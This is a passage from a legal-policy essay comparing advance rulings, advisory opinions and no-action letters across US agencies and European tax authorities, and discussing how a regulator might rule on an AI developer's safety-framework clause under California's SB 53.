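The last of these suggests a way around the hardest problem in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A regulator could have accepted OpenAI's representation that the model lacked long-range autonomy and ruled only on what the clause required of such a model. OpenAI would have lost the ruling's protection if the representation was false.

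The IRS also refuses some requests for reasons unrelated to the facts. It will not rule on hypothetical situations or alternative versions of a plan, so a company cannot submit two designs and ask which one is acceptable. It ordinarily refuses to advise a trade association on how the law applies to its members. It can turn down a question for lack of resources, but it then promises to treat other taxpayers with the same question alike and to consider adding the issue to the list. It mostly declines to give "comfort" rulings on points that published law already settles. A taxpayer that can't get a ruling may instead receive a nonbinding information letter that sets out general principles.

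New products can also end up on the list. In the 2026 version, the IRS will not rule on the tax treatment of arrangements that let employees draw earned wages before payday, or on whether somebody who lends digital assets has a taxable gain or loss. A company with a novel product may therefore find the IRS least willing to answer when the law is least settled. But even before it has published guidance on an issue, the agency may rule if the answer seems reasonably certain, and it may use its "best efforts" on a doubtful question if a ruling would be in the best interest of tax administration.

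### Asking about one legal point

The IRS ordinarily will not rule on only part of an integrated transaction, because the tax result may depend on how the steps fit together. In May 2026 it made an exception for certain corporate transactions, including reorganisations and spin-offs (in which a company distributes shares in a subsidiary to its shareholders). Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026), a company planning one of these transactions can request a ruling on a "significant issue" without asking about the rest of the transaction.

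The IRS has repeatedly changed how much of a corporate transaction it will rule on. In 2001 it would rule on some transactions only if they raised a significant issue, but its ruling then covered the entire transaction. In 2009 it began a pilot programme for rulings on single issues in spin-offs. From 2013 it ruled only on significant issues in the main types of corporate transaction, and in 2017 it again offered broader rulings on spin-offs. It ended single-issue rulings in 2024. Taxpayers and their advisers complained about how long rulings took and asked for the narrower ones back, and the IRS agreed that these would make better use of its resources and revived them. The revival also followed the September 2025 withdrawal of proposed regulations on tax-free spin-offs, according to Skinner and McElroy's *IRS Reinstates ‘Significant Issue’ Letter Rulings for § 355 Spin‑Offs and Reorganizations*.

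A significant issue is a "germane and specific issue of law" whose answer is in real doubt. An issue is germane if the agency must resolve it to determine some element of the transaction's tax treatment, and specific if the taxpayer has stated it as narrowly as possible. The taxpayer must describe the whole transaction for context, identify the issue, and state the precise ruling it wants. It must also discuss the closest legal authorities and explain why they do not resolve the issue.

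A company planning a spin-off might worry about section 355(e), which can make the parent company pay tax if the spin-off is part of a plan to sell control of either business. It can ask the IRS how that provision applies without asking whether the spin-off meets the other conditions for tax-free treatment. It must represent that, to the best of its knowledge, the transaction would otherwise satisfy section 355. In the ruling, the IRS will state that it expresses no opinion on the overall tax consequences. If the company has misjudged one of the other conditions, it could have a correct ruling on section 355(e) and still owe tax on the spin-off.

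Even when a taxpayer asks a narrow question, the IRS reserves the right to rule on any other issue in the transaction, including against the taxpayer. The programme covers only questions that are solely the responsibility of the Chief Counsel's corporate lawyers, and it is narrower than its predecessors, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Back in Business*.

This is the IRS procedure closest to what OpenAI needed in February 2026, which was an answer about one doubtful clause, with the company still responsible for everything else about the release.

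## Which agencies give opinions that bind them, and what questions do they refuse?

Other federal agencies answer companies' questions in advance. How firmly an answer binds the agency depends mainly on who gives it and whether a statute or regulation protects a requester who follows it. Shalini Bhargava Ray, a law professor, studied seven areas of regulation for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). In *Promoting Consistency and Transparency in Individualized Guidance*, published in The Regulatory Review, Ray writes that some agencies regard such advice as central to their mission. Others give none, sometimes because they think it would unfairly favour whoever receives it.

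### FTC and Justice Department opinions

The weakest answers come from staff who cannot bind their superiors, as with SEC no-action letters and staff opinions from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. But a company can also ask the FTC's commissioners for an opinion, which is much stronger.

Under the FTC's advisory opinion rules (16 CFR 1.1 to 1.4), the commissioners will consider a request, where practicable, if it raises a substantial or novel question without clear precedent or if the matter is of significant public interest. Staff can advise on other requests. If the commissioners later withdraw their own advice, they must notify the requester. They will not take action over anything the requester did in good-faith reliance on that advice, as long as it gave them all the relevant facts and stops promptly when notified. The commissioners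 make no such promise about staff advice, so they can rescind it and then bring a case against a company that followed it.

The FTC introduced these opinions in June 1962. Before then, according to Parisi's *Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions* (2025), companies mostly had to infer what they were allowed to do from the agency's enforcement cases. Parisi finds that the opinions have been little used outside health care. One possible reason is that the rules do not define "significant public interest", which leaves the FTC a lot of discretion to refuse. The FTC lists 387 opinions in its online library and describes them as staff opinions, so opinions from the commissioners are probably rare.

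The FTC also points companies to the Justice Department, whose Antitrust Division issues business review letters under 28 CFR 50.6. In these letters, the division states whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed business plan, but it remains free to sue later. The regulation adds that the division has never brought a criminal case after stating that it did not intend to act, provided the requester had made full disclosure. The SEC's similar custom appears only in an internal memo, so a business review letter gives a company slightly more to rely on, though the regulation offers no similar assurance about civil suits.

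### Customs rulings

An importer can ask US Customs and Border Protection how it will classify a product, and therefore how much duty the importer will owe. Under 19 CFR part 177, the ruling binds customs officers at every port until the agency modifies or revokes it. The ruling covers only goods identical to the sample or description in the request.

Customs can modify or revoke a ruling, but Congress has made this slow. If the ruling has been in effect for at least 60 days, 19 U.S.C. 1625 requires the agency to publish the proposal, take comments for at least 30 days, and then wait 60 days after publishing its decision before the change takes effect. This gives importers some time to adjust their orders or argue against the change.

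A customs ruling binds customs officers but not courts. Customs had for some years let the Mead Corporation import day planners duty-free, but in 1993 it classified them as bound diaries and charged 4 per cent. In *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to give the agency's ruling the strong deference that courts then gave to many agency interpretations. It noted that 46 customs offices were issuing between 10,000 and 15,000 rulings a year.

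### Health-care fraud opinions

The advisory opinions of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) concern a law that is much more dangerous for the requester. The federal anti-kickback statute makes it a felony to knowingly and wilfully pay someone to generate business that Medicare or a state health programme will fund. The department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), which investigates health-care fraud, acknowledged in *Medicare and State Health Care Programs* (1997) that people had long worried about the statute's breadth, because it seemed to cover some fairly harmless arrangements. For example, a drug company might want to pay the travel costs of poor patients who can get its treatment only at a distant hospital. The money would help the patients, but it might also steer them towards an expensive product.

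The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 required HHS to give individual opinions on such plans. The Clinton administration's budget proposal for 1998 would have repealed the requirement, even as HHS OIG was writing rules to carry it out.

HHS OIG's *Advisory Opinions FAQs*, updated in April 2026, sets out the current procedure. The requester must name itself and everyone else it knows to be involved, describe the plan in detail and supply the contracts, or drafts if there are no contracts yet. Its chief executive must certify that the facts are true and complete, with criminal penalties for false statements, and that the company intends in good faith to go ahead, though this intention can be conditional on a favourable opinion.

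HHS OIG has ten working days to accept the request, decline it or ask for more information. It then consults the Justice Department and has 60 days to issue an opinion. The clock stops while the office waits for information from the requester or an outside expert.

The fee for an HHS OIG opinion has to cover the department's costs. Simple requests now cost between $5,000 and $8,000, and complex ones about $10,000 or more. In 1998 most opinions cost $1,500 to $3,000. Requesters can ask for an estimate, or set an amount at which the office must check with them before doing more work. The office has usually issued between half a dozen and two dozen opinions a year, so the programme is small compared with customs rulings.

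In these opinions, the office assesses risk and does not decide whether the plan is legal. A kickback is a crime only if somebody intended it as one, and HHS OIG explained in 1997 that it could not reliably judge intent from papers the requester had written. Investigators usually need extensive interviews for that. The office instead asks whether the plan has enough limits and controls to make fraud unlikely. For the drug company, it might check whether the travel money goes only to patients who could not otherwise afford the trip. If the risk is low, the office agrees not to impose sanctions, even if the plan technically breaks the law. In an unfavourable opinion, the office declines to promise this because it sees too much risk, but it does not find that the company has broken the law or forbid the plan.

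An AI regulator could use the same approach when a ruling depends on something nobody can establish in advance. It could leave open whether a model has a dangerous capability and ask whether the proposed safeguards would be adequate if it did.

A favourable opinion binds HHS and the requester but no other agency, including the Justice Department, which prosecutes kickbacks. In *Medicare and State Health Care Programs* (1998), which contains the final rules, HHS OIG described HHS as uniquely "compelled by statute" to bind itself in criminal as well as civil matters. (Congress had already required the Justice Department to give opinions on foreign bribery, but a favourable one creates only a presumption that the conduct is lawful.) In its FAQs, however, HHS OIG promises protection only from its own administrative sanctions. Prosecution seems unlikely after the Justice Department has been consulted,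 but a requester has no guarantee against it.

Nobody may use a company's failure to seek an opinion as evidence that it intended to break the law.

### How an HHS opinion ends

HHS OIG can "rescind" an opinion, canceling it from the date of issue, only if the requester failed to disclose facts that it knew, or should have known, were material. The IRS is stricter, since it can revoke a ruling retroactively over an honest mistake. The difference may be small in practice, because an HHS opinion protects an arrangement only if the arrangement matches the facts in the request.

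If the requester disclosed everything, the office can only "terminate" or "modify" the opinion for the future. The office must first notify the requester and give it a chance to respond. The requester faces no sanction for what it did earlier in good faith if it promptly stops or makes the required changes. If the requester cannot stop at once, the office ordinarily allows a reasonable period to unwind the arrangement, and the opinion's protection continues during that period. An AI developer whose model already has millions of users might need such a period.

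HHS OIG may terminate or modify an opinion if the law or the industry changes, if the arrangement works out differently from the plan, or if advances in medical science or technology increase the risk. It does not monitor arrangements for such changes and expects requesters to ask for a modification. Without one, an opinion may lose its force before the office sends any notice. AI changes quickly enough that a regulator with similar powers to terminate or modify opinions might use them often.

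### Declaratory orders

HHS needed its own statute to issue binding opinions, but most federal agencies already have a general power to do something similar. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency "may issue a declaratory order to terminate a controversy or remove uncertainty" (5 U.S.C. 554(e)). A declaratory order settles a legal question without punishing anyone. According to ACUS's *Declaratory Orders* (2015), the order binds the agency and the named party on the facts assumed in it. The agency can take a different position in a later proceeding but must explain why.

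ACUS recommends these orders for defining terms of art and for explaining how existing rules apply to a planned transaction. An agency can also use them to interpret documents it has issued, such as permits. A safety framework does not quite fit the last category, because the developer writes it. An agency could presumably still interpret a framework if it enforced a statute requiring the developer to follow that framework.

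Agencies seldom issue declaratory orders. In 1984, Burnele Powell found a "generally unreceptive, if not hostile view of the device" among agencies. He suspected that regulators disliked giving immunity to potential wrongdoers by telling them exactly where the boundaries were. *A Reexamination of Federal Agency Use of Declaratory Orders* (Lubbers and Morant, 2004), which recounts Powell's study, found the orders still "curiously ignored." By 2015, only five agencies had formal procedures for them, and only the federal energy and communications regulators issued them regularly, according to The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Agency Use of Declaratory Orders* (2015).

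Agencies hesitate to issue binding orders mainly because people can challenge them in court. Emily Bremer, a law professor who wrote the report behind the ACUS recommendation, thought agencies worried too much about this. Courts were increasingly willing to review non-binding guidance too, so an agency gained less by avoiding a formal order. Courts had also accepted that an agency could often issue a binding order without a trial-type hearing. ACUS added that courts typically deferred to an agency's position in a declaratory order. That argument is weaker now because the Supreme Court in 2024 overruled *Chevron*, the precedent behind the strongest form of deference.

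The FTC has occasionally issued declaratory orders. In a 1964 case involving Chesebrough-Pond's, the companies had dropped a practice as soon as the FTC challenged it. The commissioners decided a cease-and-desist order was inappropriate and, at the companies' request, issued a declaratory order stating their view of the law.

The table lists these devices roughly from the weakest commitment to the strongest. The order is a matter of judgement, especially near the bottom.

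| Device | Legal source | What happens if the agency changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| SEC no-action letter | 17 CFR 202.1(d) | The Commission can still sue, though it rarely departs from the staff's position |
| FTC staff opinion | 16 CFR 1.3(c) | The commissioners can rescind it and bring a case |
| Justice Department business review letter | 28 CFR 50.6 | The Antitrust Division can sue, but has never brought a criminal case after full disclosure |
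| FTC Commission opinion | 16 CFR 1.3(b) | The FTC will not act over earlier good-faith reliance |
| Customs ruling | 19 U.S.C. 1625; 19 CFR part 177 | Customs must give public notice and take comments if the ruling has been in effect for 60 days |
| HHS advisory opinion | 42 U.S.C. 1320a-7d(b); 42 CFR part 1008 | HHS OIG will not punish earlier good-faith reliance, and ordinarily allows time to unwind |
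| Declaratory order | 5 U.S.C. 554(e) | The agency must justify its new position in a later proceeding |

### Hypotheticals and conduct under investigation

The SEC, the IRS, the FTC and HHS OIG all refuse hypothetical questions. HHS OIG explained in 1997 that two arrangements that look alike may differ in the parties' intentions or in some added detail, and that it didn't think it could list every detail that might change the answer. It also didn't want companies to ask about their competitors' practices, because an outsider cannot confirm the facts.

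HHS OIG also turns down general questions of interpretation and requests about "model" arrangements that other companies might copy. Under the same approach, an AI developer could not just ask what "large-scale internal deployment" means. It would have to describe a planned deployment and ask whether the phrase covered it. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration's rule *Advisory opinions* (21 CFR 10.85) lets people request an opinion on "a matter of general applicability".

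Agencies are also wary of advising on conduct that somebody is already investigating. The FTC ordinarily considers a request inappropriate if "the same or substantially the same course of action" is under investigation, even if the requester is not the target. Frontier developers train and test their models in similar ways, so an investigation of one could prevent the others from getting advice.

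HHS OIG used to have a stricter version of this rule, without the word "ordinarily". It was one of the most common reasons for rejecting a request, according to *What OIG's Removal of a Frequently Cited Basis for Rejecting Advisory Opinion Requests Means* (Michael, 2022). HHS OIG removed it in January 2022 (HHS OIG, 2022). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which gives separate opinions on doctors' financial relationships, has a narrower rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. CMS may refuse a request about conduct that closely resembles something under investigation if an opinion could interfere with the case. An AI regulator could reasonably adopt the CMS rule, since it protects investigations without stopping advice to everyone else.

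### Questions that need testing

A more serious obstacle for an AI developer is that some agencies refuse to answer questions that need new evidence. HHS OIG will not give an opinion if it could reach an informed one only after "extensive investigation, clinical study, testing, or collateral inquiry". This rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after the 2022 change, and CMS has a rule with the same wording.

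The FTC has the same exclusion in 16 CFR 1.1(b)(2). Its rule dates from 1979, so HHS probably copied the wording. The FTC's version is slightly softer because such requests are only "ordinarily" inappropriate. The text refers to any "request for advice", and the commissioners had already followed a similar practice in their own opinions, although the exclusion follows a sentence about staff advice and Parisi treats it as a limit on staff.

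In one of those opinions, the FTC (1977) considered a proposed programme to give service stations a "Dealer Operated" seal. The commissioners could not tell whether only stations owned and operated by dealers could join. They had no antitrust objection if the programme was open to any station that supplied the required services. If it excluded stations for other reasons, they could not approve it without a factual inquiry, which was "not undertaken in the context of advisory opinions". The requester still learned which facts would make the programme acceptable.

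The exclusion matters for AI because most claims about what a model can do depend on testing. Suppose a developer wants to announce that its new model cannot carry out a long cyberattack without human help. The FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for their claims before making them, including unintended claims that people could reasonably take from the advertisement. If the developer asked the FTC whether its announcement was accurate, the staff would have to test the model or examine the company's tests in depth, so they would ordinarily refuse to give an opinion.

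The developer might do better to describe its test results, represent that they were accurate, and ask the narrower question of whether they would support a particular sentence. This would avoid new testing, but the FTC would still have to judge whether the tests measured the right thing. The word "extensive" leaves the FTC some room to do so. HHS OIG can consult an expert on a non-legal question at the requester's expense. Under such a rule, a few days of expert advice on a published evaluation would probably be acceptable, but developing a new evaluation, which the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would have required, would not.

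### When no statute or rule protects the requester

A company with only a staff letter, or an official's word by phone, may still ask a court to hold the government to it. The usual argument is estoppel, which nearly always fails against the federal government when the claimant seeks money.

Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. Before taking extra work as a school bus driver, he asked a Navy personnel office about the limit, and the office gave him an out-of-date rule. He lost six months of payments, worth almost $4,000. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, and an official's mistake cannot change that. The Court left open whether estoppel could succeed in other kinds of case, but noted that it had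 reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

State courts have their own rules on estoppel. In *City of Long Beach v. Mansell* (1970), the California Supreme Court held that estoppel can bind a government body if the injustice of not applying it is serious enough to justify the effect on public policy. That could help a developer facing a penalty under SB 53, though the test is hard to meet.

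A person who relied on an agency's interpretation has a better chance in court when the government wants to punish them, because due process requires fair notice of what the law forbids. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), prosecutors charged a company under an 1899 statute with discharging waste into a river. The Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the statute, had long interpreted it as covering only waste that obstructed navigation. The Supreme Court held that the statute covered other waste too, but that the company should have been allowed to show that the Corps had misled it.

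Lower courts have extended the idea to civil fines. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of a rule on disposing of toxic solvents. The court still threw out a $25,000 fine, because the company could not have learned of that interpretation from the rule or the agency's other statements.

Fair notice is probably more useful to an AI developer than estoppel, since SB 53 imposes civil penalties. But both companies in these cases were trying to understand rules the government had written, and a court may have less sympathy for a developer that finds its own safety framework unclear. The developer would be in a stronger position if it had asked the regulator about the clause and followed the answer, because even a non-binding letter could then be evidence that the regulator had misled it.

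ACUS's *Individualized Guidance* (2024) recommends that agencies try to avoid such disputes. If people followed an agency's guidance without having a right to rely on it, ACUS advises the agency, where appropriate and lawful, to reduce or waive penalties for past conduct or to enforce its new position only against future conduct.

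## Who can read a letter, and whom does it affect besides the requester?

An agency's answer to one company also matters to competitors, who want to know whether they can do the same thing, and to shareholders, workers or customers, who may want to sue over conduct the agency has cleared. Some agencies publish the answer with the requester's name, some publish it without the name, and some have kept it secret.

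### What American agencies publish

Before 1970 the SEC staff had no general policy of publishing its letters, so a law firm that handled many requests presumably knew far more about the staff's thinking than one that handled few. In October 1970 the Commission announced that it would make the letters public, and the rule appeared in the Federal Register that November. The rule is now 17 CFR 200.81, *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters…*.

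Under the rule, anyone may inspect and copy both the request and the reply as soon as practicable after the Commission's staff have answered. A requester can ask for a delay of up to 120 days if it gives reasons. If the staff refuse the delay, the requester can withdraw its request for a letter. The rule doesn't cover the staff's comments on registration statements and other documents that companies file.

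The 120 days run from the date of the staff's reply, whether or not the requester has carried out its plan. An AI developer could keep the letter confidential until after launch if it planned to release the model within weeks of the reply, but not if it planned to use the model internally for a year first.

Publication made it much easier for outsiders to study the staff's decisions. By 1971 the writer Lowenfels could examine the process from published letters alone, and Lockhart notes that this study reaffirmed most of Lockhart's recommendations.

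For decades the IRS published selected rulings and kept the rest private. In the early 1970s Tax Analysts and Advocates, a non-profit group, sued for the private letter rulings under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act covered them. Congress responded in 1976 with section 6110 of the tax code, *Public inspection of written determinations*. The section opens the text of each ruling and its background file to the public but protects the taxpayer's identity.

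Before releasing a ruling, IRS staff delete names, addresses and identifying numbers. They also substitute a symbol for any date that could reveal who the taxpayer is. The IRS normally releases the text about three months after notifying the taxpayer, as it did with the energy-credit revocation. A taxpayer that has not completed the transaction can ask for a longer delay. A taxpayer that thinks the IRS has deleted too little can go to the Tax Court, and an outsider who thinks it has deleted too much can also sue.

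HHS OIG promptly publishes its opinions in redacted form, but its regulations let it issue a press release naming the requester and describing its decision. The public may be able to obtain the requester's documents under the Freedom of Information Act, though drafts and internal papers from HHS OIG or the Justice Department are generally exempt.

Removing a frontier developer's name from a letter would do little to hide its identity. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their safety frameworks are public, so anyone could search for the disputed sentence and find out who wrote it. An AI regulator would probably do better to name the requester, as the SEC does, and withhold sensitive technical details such as a method for getting past a safeguard.

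### Secret tax rulings in Europe

Many European tax authorities also gave companies advance rulings, but kept them secret. In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published hundreds of rulings that Luxembourg had given to more than 300 companies. The documents came from the Luxembourg office of the accounting firm PwC, which had obtained the rulings for its clients. Newspapers called the affair LuxLeaks.

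Many of the rulings approved arrangements in which a multinational company moved profits through Luxembourg subsidiaries and paid very little tax on them. Typically, a subsidiary in a high-tax country borrowed from a Luxembourg subsidiary of the same group and deducted the interest it paid. Other countries lost tax revenue and smaller competitors without such arrangements paid more tax, but neither could object to the rulings because they had never seen them.

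The European Commission had already opened formal inquiries in June 2014 into tax rulings for Apple in Ireland, Starbucks in the Netherlands and a Fiat finance company in Luxembourg. EU law restricts state aid, which includes tax advantages that a government gives only to particular companies. The Commission decided in 2015 that Starbucks and Fiat had each received between €20 million and €30 million in unlawful aid, and in 2016 that Apple had received up to €13 billion.

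The courts then rejected much of the Commission's case. The EU's General Court annulled the Starbucks decision in 2019. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the Fiat decision in 2022 because the Commission had measured the ruling against the wrong tax rules. In 2023 the Commission also lost cases about Luxembourg's rulings for Amazon and Engie. But in September 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the decision against Apple. A secret ruling could therefore be lawful, but outsiders could not find out whether it was.

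Apple had to pay the money to Ireland, even though Ireland's tax authority had issued the rulings and its government had defended them in court. The rulings did not protect Apple from another authority with power over the same conduct. An AI developer with a favourable reading from California would face a similar risk from federal or European regulators.

Since 2017, EU tax authorities have automatically exchanged information about their cross-border rulings. This helps other governments, but competitors and the public still can't read the rulings. Secrecy also affects AI developers in the United States, where the White House has not published its framework for reviewing models before release.

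### Can a competitor rely on somebody else's letter?

Once an agency publishes a letter, other companies treat it as guidance. In practice, SEC letters can work much like precedents. Under SEC rules, a company that wants to leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot at its annual meeting must tell the SEC why and should, where possible, cite recent authority, such as earlier staff letters.

Formally, however, the protection usually belongs to the requester alone. HHS OIG takes the most restrictive position. Its *Advisory Opinion Process* describes published opinions as being for "informational purposes only", and a company that didn't join the request cannot introduce the opinion as evidence that it obeyed the law. A Code of Federal Regulations provision bars anyone from citing private letter rulings as precedent, though it doesn't change any precedential status that excise-tax rulings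 already had.

This restriction makes sense because a small difference in another company's facts could change the answer, and because staff would have to write each letter as carefully as a regulation if it protected a whole industry. But the restriction can be unfair when two companies are in the same position and only one has a letter.

### IBM v. United States

That happened to IBM in the 1950s. IBM and Remington Rand were the two competitors in the market for larger electronic computers, and both paid a 10 per cent excise tax on "business machines". On 13 April 1955 Remington asked the IRS to rule that two of its Univac models were exempt. The IRS agreed two days later, in a short telegram.

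IBM heard about the telegram from its customers. On 13 July it requested the same ruling for its Type 604 computer, which was identical to the Univac machines in all significant respects, in a letter marked "Urgent! Please Expedite". The IRS didn't reply for more than two years, and IBM kept paying the tax. Meanwhile, Remington sold and leased its machines tax-free, and the IRS refunded Remington almost $87,000 for the period before the telegram.

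The IRS eventually decided that the telegram had been wrong. In May 1957 it told Remington that it intended to revoke the ruling for the future only, and gave the company a chance to object. Remington met with IRS officials in June and sent written arguments in July. The revocation took effect on 1 February 1958. The IRS gave IBM no such warning before informing it on 26 November 1957 that its machines were taxable, for the past as well as the future.

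IBM sued for $13.3 million. It conceded that its computers were business machines and taxable under the statute, but complained that the IRS had collected the tax from it and not from its competitor. The government answered that each taxpayer's liability depends on the law and its own facts, even if the IRS has treated another taxpayer more generously.

In *International Business Machines Corporation v. the United States* (1965), the majority of the U.S. Court of Claims decided for IBM under section 7805(b), which lets the IRS limit a ruling to the future. The majority reasoned that Congress had given the IRS this power to prevent unfair results, so the IRS had to consider how a ruling would affect comparable taxpayers, and a court could overturn an unreasonable choice. An older statute protected Remington while the telegram was in effect, so the IRS could no longer treat the two companies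 equally by taxing Remington for that period. But it could have applied IBM's unfavourable ruling only from February 1958, when Remington's tax also began. The court held that the IRS had to do so and ordered a refund for the six years from January 1952.

IBM did not have to prove that it had lost sales. It had passed nearly all of the tax on to its customers and could recover that part only with their written consent. It had collected 3,190 consents, covering more than $11 million.

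The majority said that IBM had no right to rely on Remington's ruling. IBM won because it had promptly asked for its own ruling, and the IRS had to treat that request fairly. A competitor that had read about the telegram and stopped paying the tax without requesting a ruling could not have made that argument.

Chief Judge Cowen dissented, though he called IBM's treatment "deplorable". He thought Congress had meant section 7805(b) to protect people who had relied on an earlier position, which IBM had not done. He also noted that in 1956 the Senate had voted to let taxpayers rely on unpublished rulings issued to others, but the House never acted on the proposal. He feared the decision would make private rulings less useful, presumably because the IRS would issue them less freely if a mistake in one could cost it the tax from a whole industry.

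### How later courts narrowed the decision

Later judges mostly shared Cowen's concerns. Within the year the Court of Claims, sitting with all its judges, rejected similar arguments in *Knetsch* and *Bornstein*, where the taxpayers had never requested rulings. In *Knetsch* the court said its decision for IBM had rested on "the particular circumstances in that case".

In *Florida Power & Light Company v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2004), the company sought a refund of about $205,000 in heavy-vehicle tax on 411 utility vehicles, nearly all with a hook for towing trailers. It cited private letter rulings that had exempted other utilities, including one on a vehicle with the same kind of hook. The judges held that the hook made the vehicles taxable, and that earlier decisions had "effectively limited" IBM's victory to its facts. Florida Power & Light had never asked for its own ruling,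 so it could not demand the same treatment as companies that had.

Other appeals courts have gone further. The Eighth Circuit decided in 1999 that a later Supreme Court case had ruled out IBM's argument. In 2011 the Third Circuit objected that, under that argument, one IRS mistake could cancel a tax for everyone. In its *Action on Decision* (2012), the IRS announced that it would not follow the 1965 decision, even for taxpayers who have applied for rulings. It argued that equal treatment of this kind would shift the burden to taxpayers who could not find a favoured competitor to compare themselves with.

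The IRS cannot overrule a court, so a taxpayer with nearly identical facts might still win where the decision remains a precedent, but it would be unwise to plan on it. A company that sees a competitor's favourable letter is better off requesting its own at once, since a request costs little compared with the tax or penalty at stake.

An AI developer would find IBM's argument even harder to use. IBM and Remington sold nearly identical machines under the same statute, whereas each developer writes its own framework. A ruling that OpenAI's clause depends on autonomy would be little help in interpreting a differently worded clause at another company. A ruling on the wording of SB 53 itself would be more useful to competitors, because that wording applies to all of them.

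### Can an outsider challenge a letter in court?

A person who dislikes an SEC no-action letter usually can't get a court to cancel it. New York City's pension fund tried after a dispute with Cracker Barrel, a restaurant chain. In January 1991 the company announced that it would no longer employ people who did not show "normal heterosexual values", and it fired several gay employees. After protests and boycotts it withdrew the policy, but it did not rehire the workers it had fired.

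The pension fund, which owned shares in Cracker Barrel, proposed that shareholders vote on banning such discrimination. Companies could leave out proposals about "ordinary business operations", but since 1976 the SEC had said this exception did not cover matters with significant policy implications. Cracker Barrel asked the staff whether the SEC would act if the company left the proposal out, and the fund wrote to oppose the request.

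The staff sided with the company in October 1992. They also announced a new policy for all companies, under which a proposal about a company's general workforce would count as ordinary business even if it raised a social issue. The Commission reviewed and upheld the letter. The fund and two other investors then sued the SEC, arguing that it could not abandon its 1976 position without first inviting public comment. A district judge agreed and barred the SEC from issuing letters that contradicted the old policy.

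The Second Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1995). It held that a no-action letter does not bind the SEC, the company, the shareholders or the courts, and so could not have amended a binding rule. The investors also argued that the new policy was arbitrary, but the court said they could make that argument by suing Cracker Barrel or any other company that excluded their proposal.

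This left the investors with a remedy, but a slow and expensive one. They could no longer overturn the policy in a single case and would have to sue each company separately, usually in the few weeks before an annual meeting. The SEC dropped the policy in 1998.

Other appeals courts have reached the same result for a different reason: the securities statutes let them directly review only an "order" of the Commission. In *Kixmiller v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1974), the Commission had declined to consider the staff's letter, so there was no order to review. In *Board of Trade of City of Chicago v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989), two futures exchanges challenged a staff letter but could not get it reviewed either, although it let a competing options-trading system avoid the regulatory burden of registering as an exchange.

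The appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi has been more willing to intervene when an agency withdraws a letter. In 2014 staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) gave a New Zealand university a no-action letter for PredictIt, a small market for betting on political events. Among other things, the university promised to limit each trader to $850 per contract. In 2022 the staff withdrew the letter, accused the university of breaking its terms but didn't say which ones, and told it to close the market within six months.

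The university did not sue, but traders, academics and companies involved in the market did. In the Fifth Circuit's *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023), two of the three judges treated the letter as a kind of licence and its withdrawal as a final decision that a court could review. They ordered a preliminary injunction because the CFTC had probably acted arbitrarily. Under the CFTC's regulations, a beneficiary "may rely" on a no-action letter, and the majority inferred from this that the agency had given up some of its freedom to enforce. The decision departed from other federal appeals courts' approach, according to Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators*.

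A year later the same court, the Fifth Circuit, refused to extend this reasoning to the SEC in *National Center for Public Policy Research v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2024). A conservative group had asked the supermarket company Kroger to report on the risks of leaving "viewpoint" and "ideology" out of its equal opportunity policy, and SEC staff had agreed that Kroger could exclude the proposal. The majority dismissed the group's case because Kroger had put the proposal to a vote anyway. It had won less than 2 per cent. The majority added that the staff's letter was not an order and, unlike the CFTC's letter, came with no promise that anyone could rely on it.

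Judge Edith Jones disagreed. She noted that an SEC rule lets the public rely on certain staff statements as the view of a division, so the difference between the agencies is smaller than the majority suggested. She also wrote that the SEC had not pointed to any case in which the Commission overrode a no-action letter and brought an enforcement action. This is evidence, though still not proof, that the letters are dependable in practice, and it is much more recent than the 1977 memo.

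The two Fifth Circuit decisions suggest that an agency can't easily promise that people can rely on its letters and also keep courts from reviewing them. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a *Michigan Law Review* article, argues that courts should not review no-action letters because they are choices about whom to prosecute. That argument is persuasive when an outsider wants to force an agency to bring a case, but weaker for PredictIt, whose backers wanted to keep a permission people had relied on for eight years. Bloomberg Law's *SEC, CFTC Come Under Fire for Letters Blessing Company Actions* reports that some lawyers expect agency staff to become more hesitant about issuing letters.

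On this reasoning, a developer whose favourable AI letter was withdrawn would have a better chance in court than a watchdog that wanted one cancelled. These cases apply federal law, but state law would decide who could challenge a letter from California's Attorney General.

### How much weight do courts give a letter?

A letter can still influence a case between private parties. In the Cracker Barrel case, the Second Circuit described no-action letters as persuasive but entitled to less deference than formal policy statements. It noted that district judges had almost always analysed the question for themselves, even when they agreed with the staff. In 1986, one judge issued a preliminary injunction against the tobacco company American Brands after finding that it had broken the shareholder-proposal rule, even though the company held a favourable letter.

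In 1998, Nagy found much less independence among judges. They had described the letters as law, orders, rulings, informal opinions and decisions about prosecution. Many treated the staff's view as if the full Commission had adopted it, and accepted it without analysing the statute or rule themselves. Nagy argued that this automatic deference had no basis in legal doctrine and that courts should examine a letter's reasoning before relying on it.

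Both accounts can be right. The Second Circuit was describing disputes over shareholder proposals, in which the company and the shareholder had often both argued to the staff. Nagy was writing about the letters generally, most of which contain only one side's account of the facts. Her advice seems sound, because a judge who treats a letter granted out of sympathy as an interpretation of the law could extend the staff's leniency to people in very different circumstances.

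### When reliance protects against private suits

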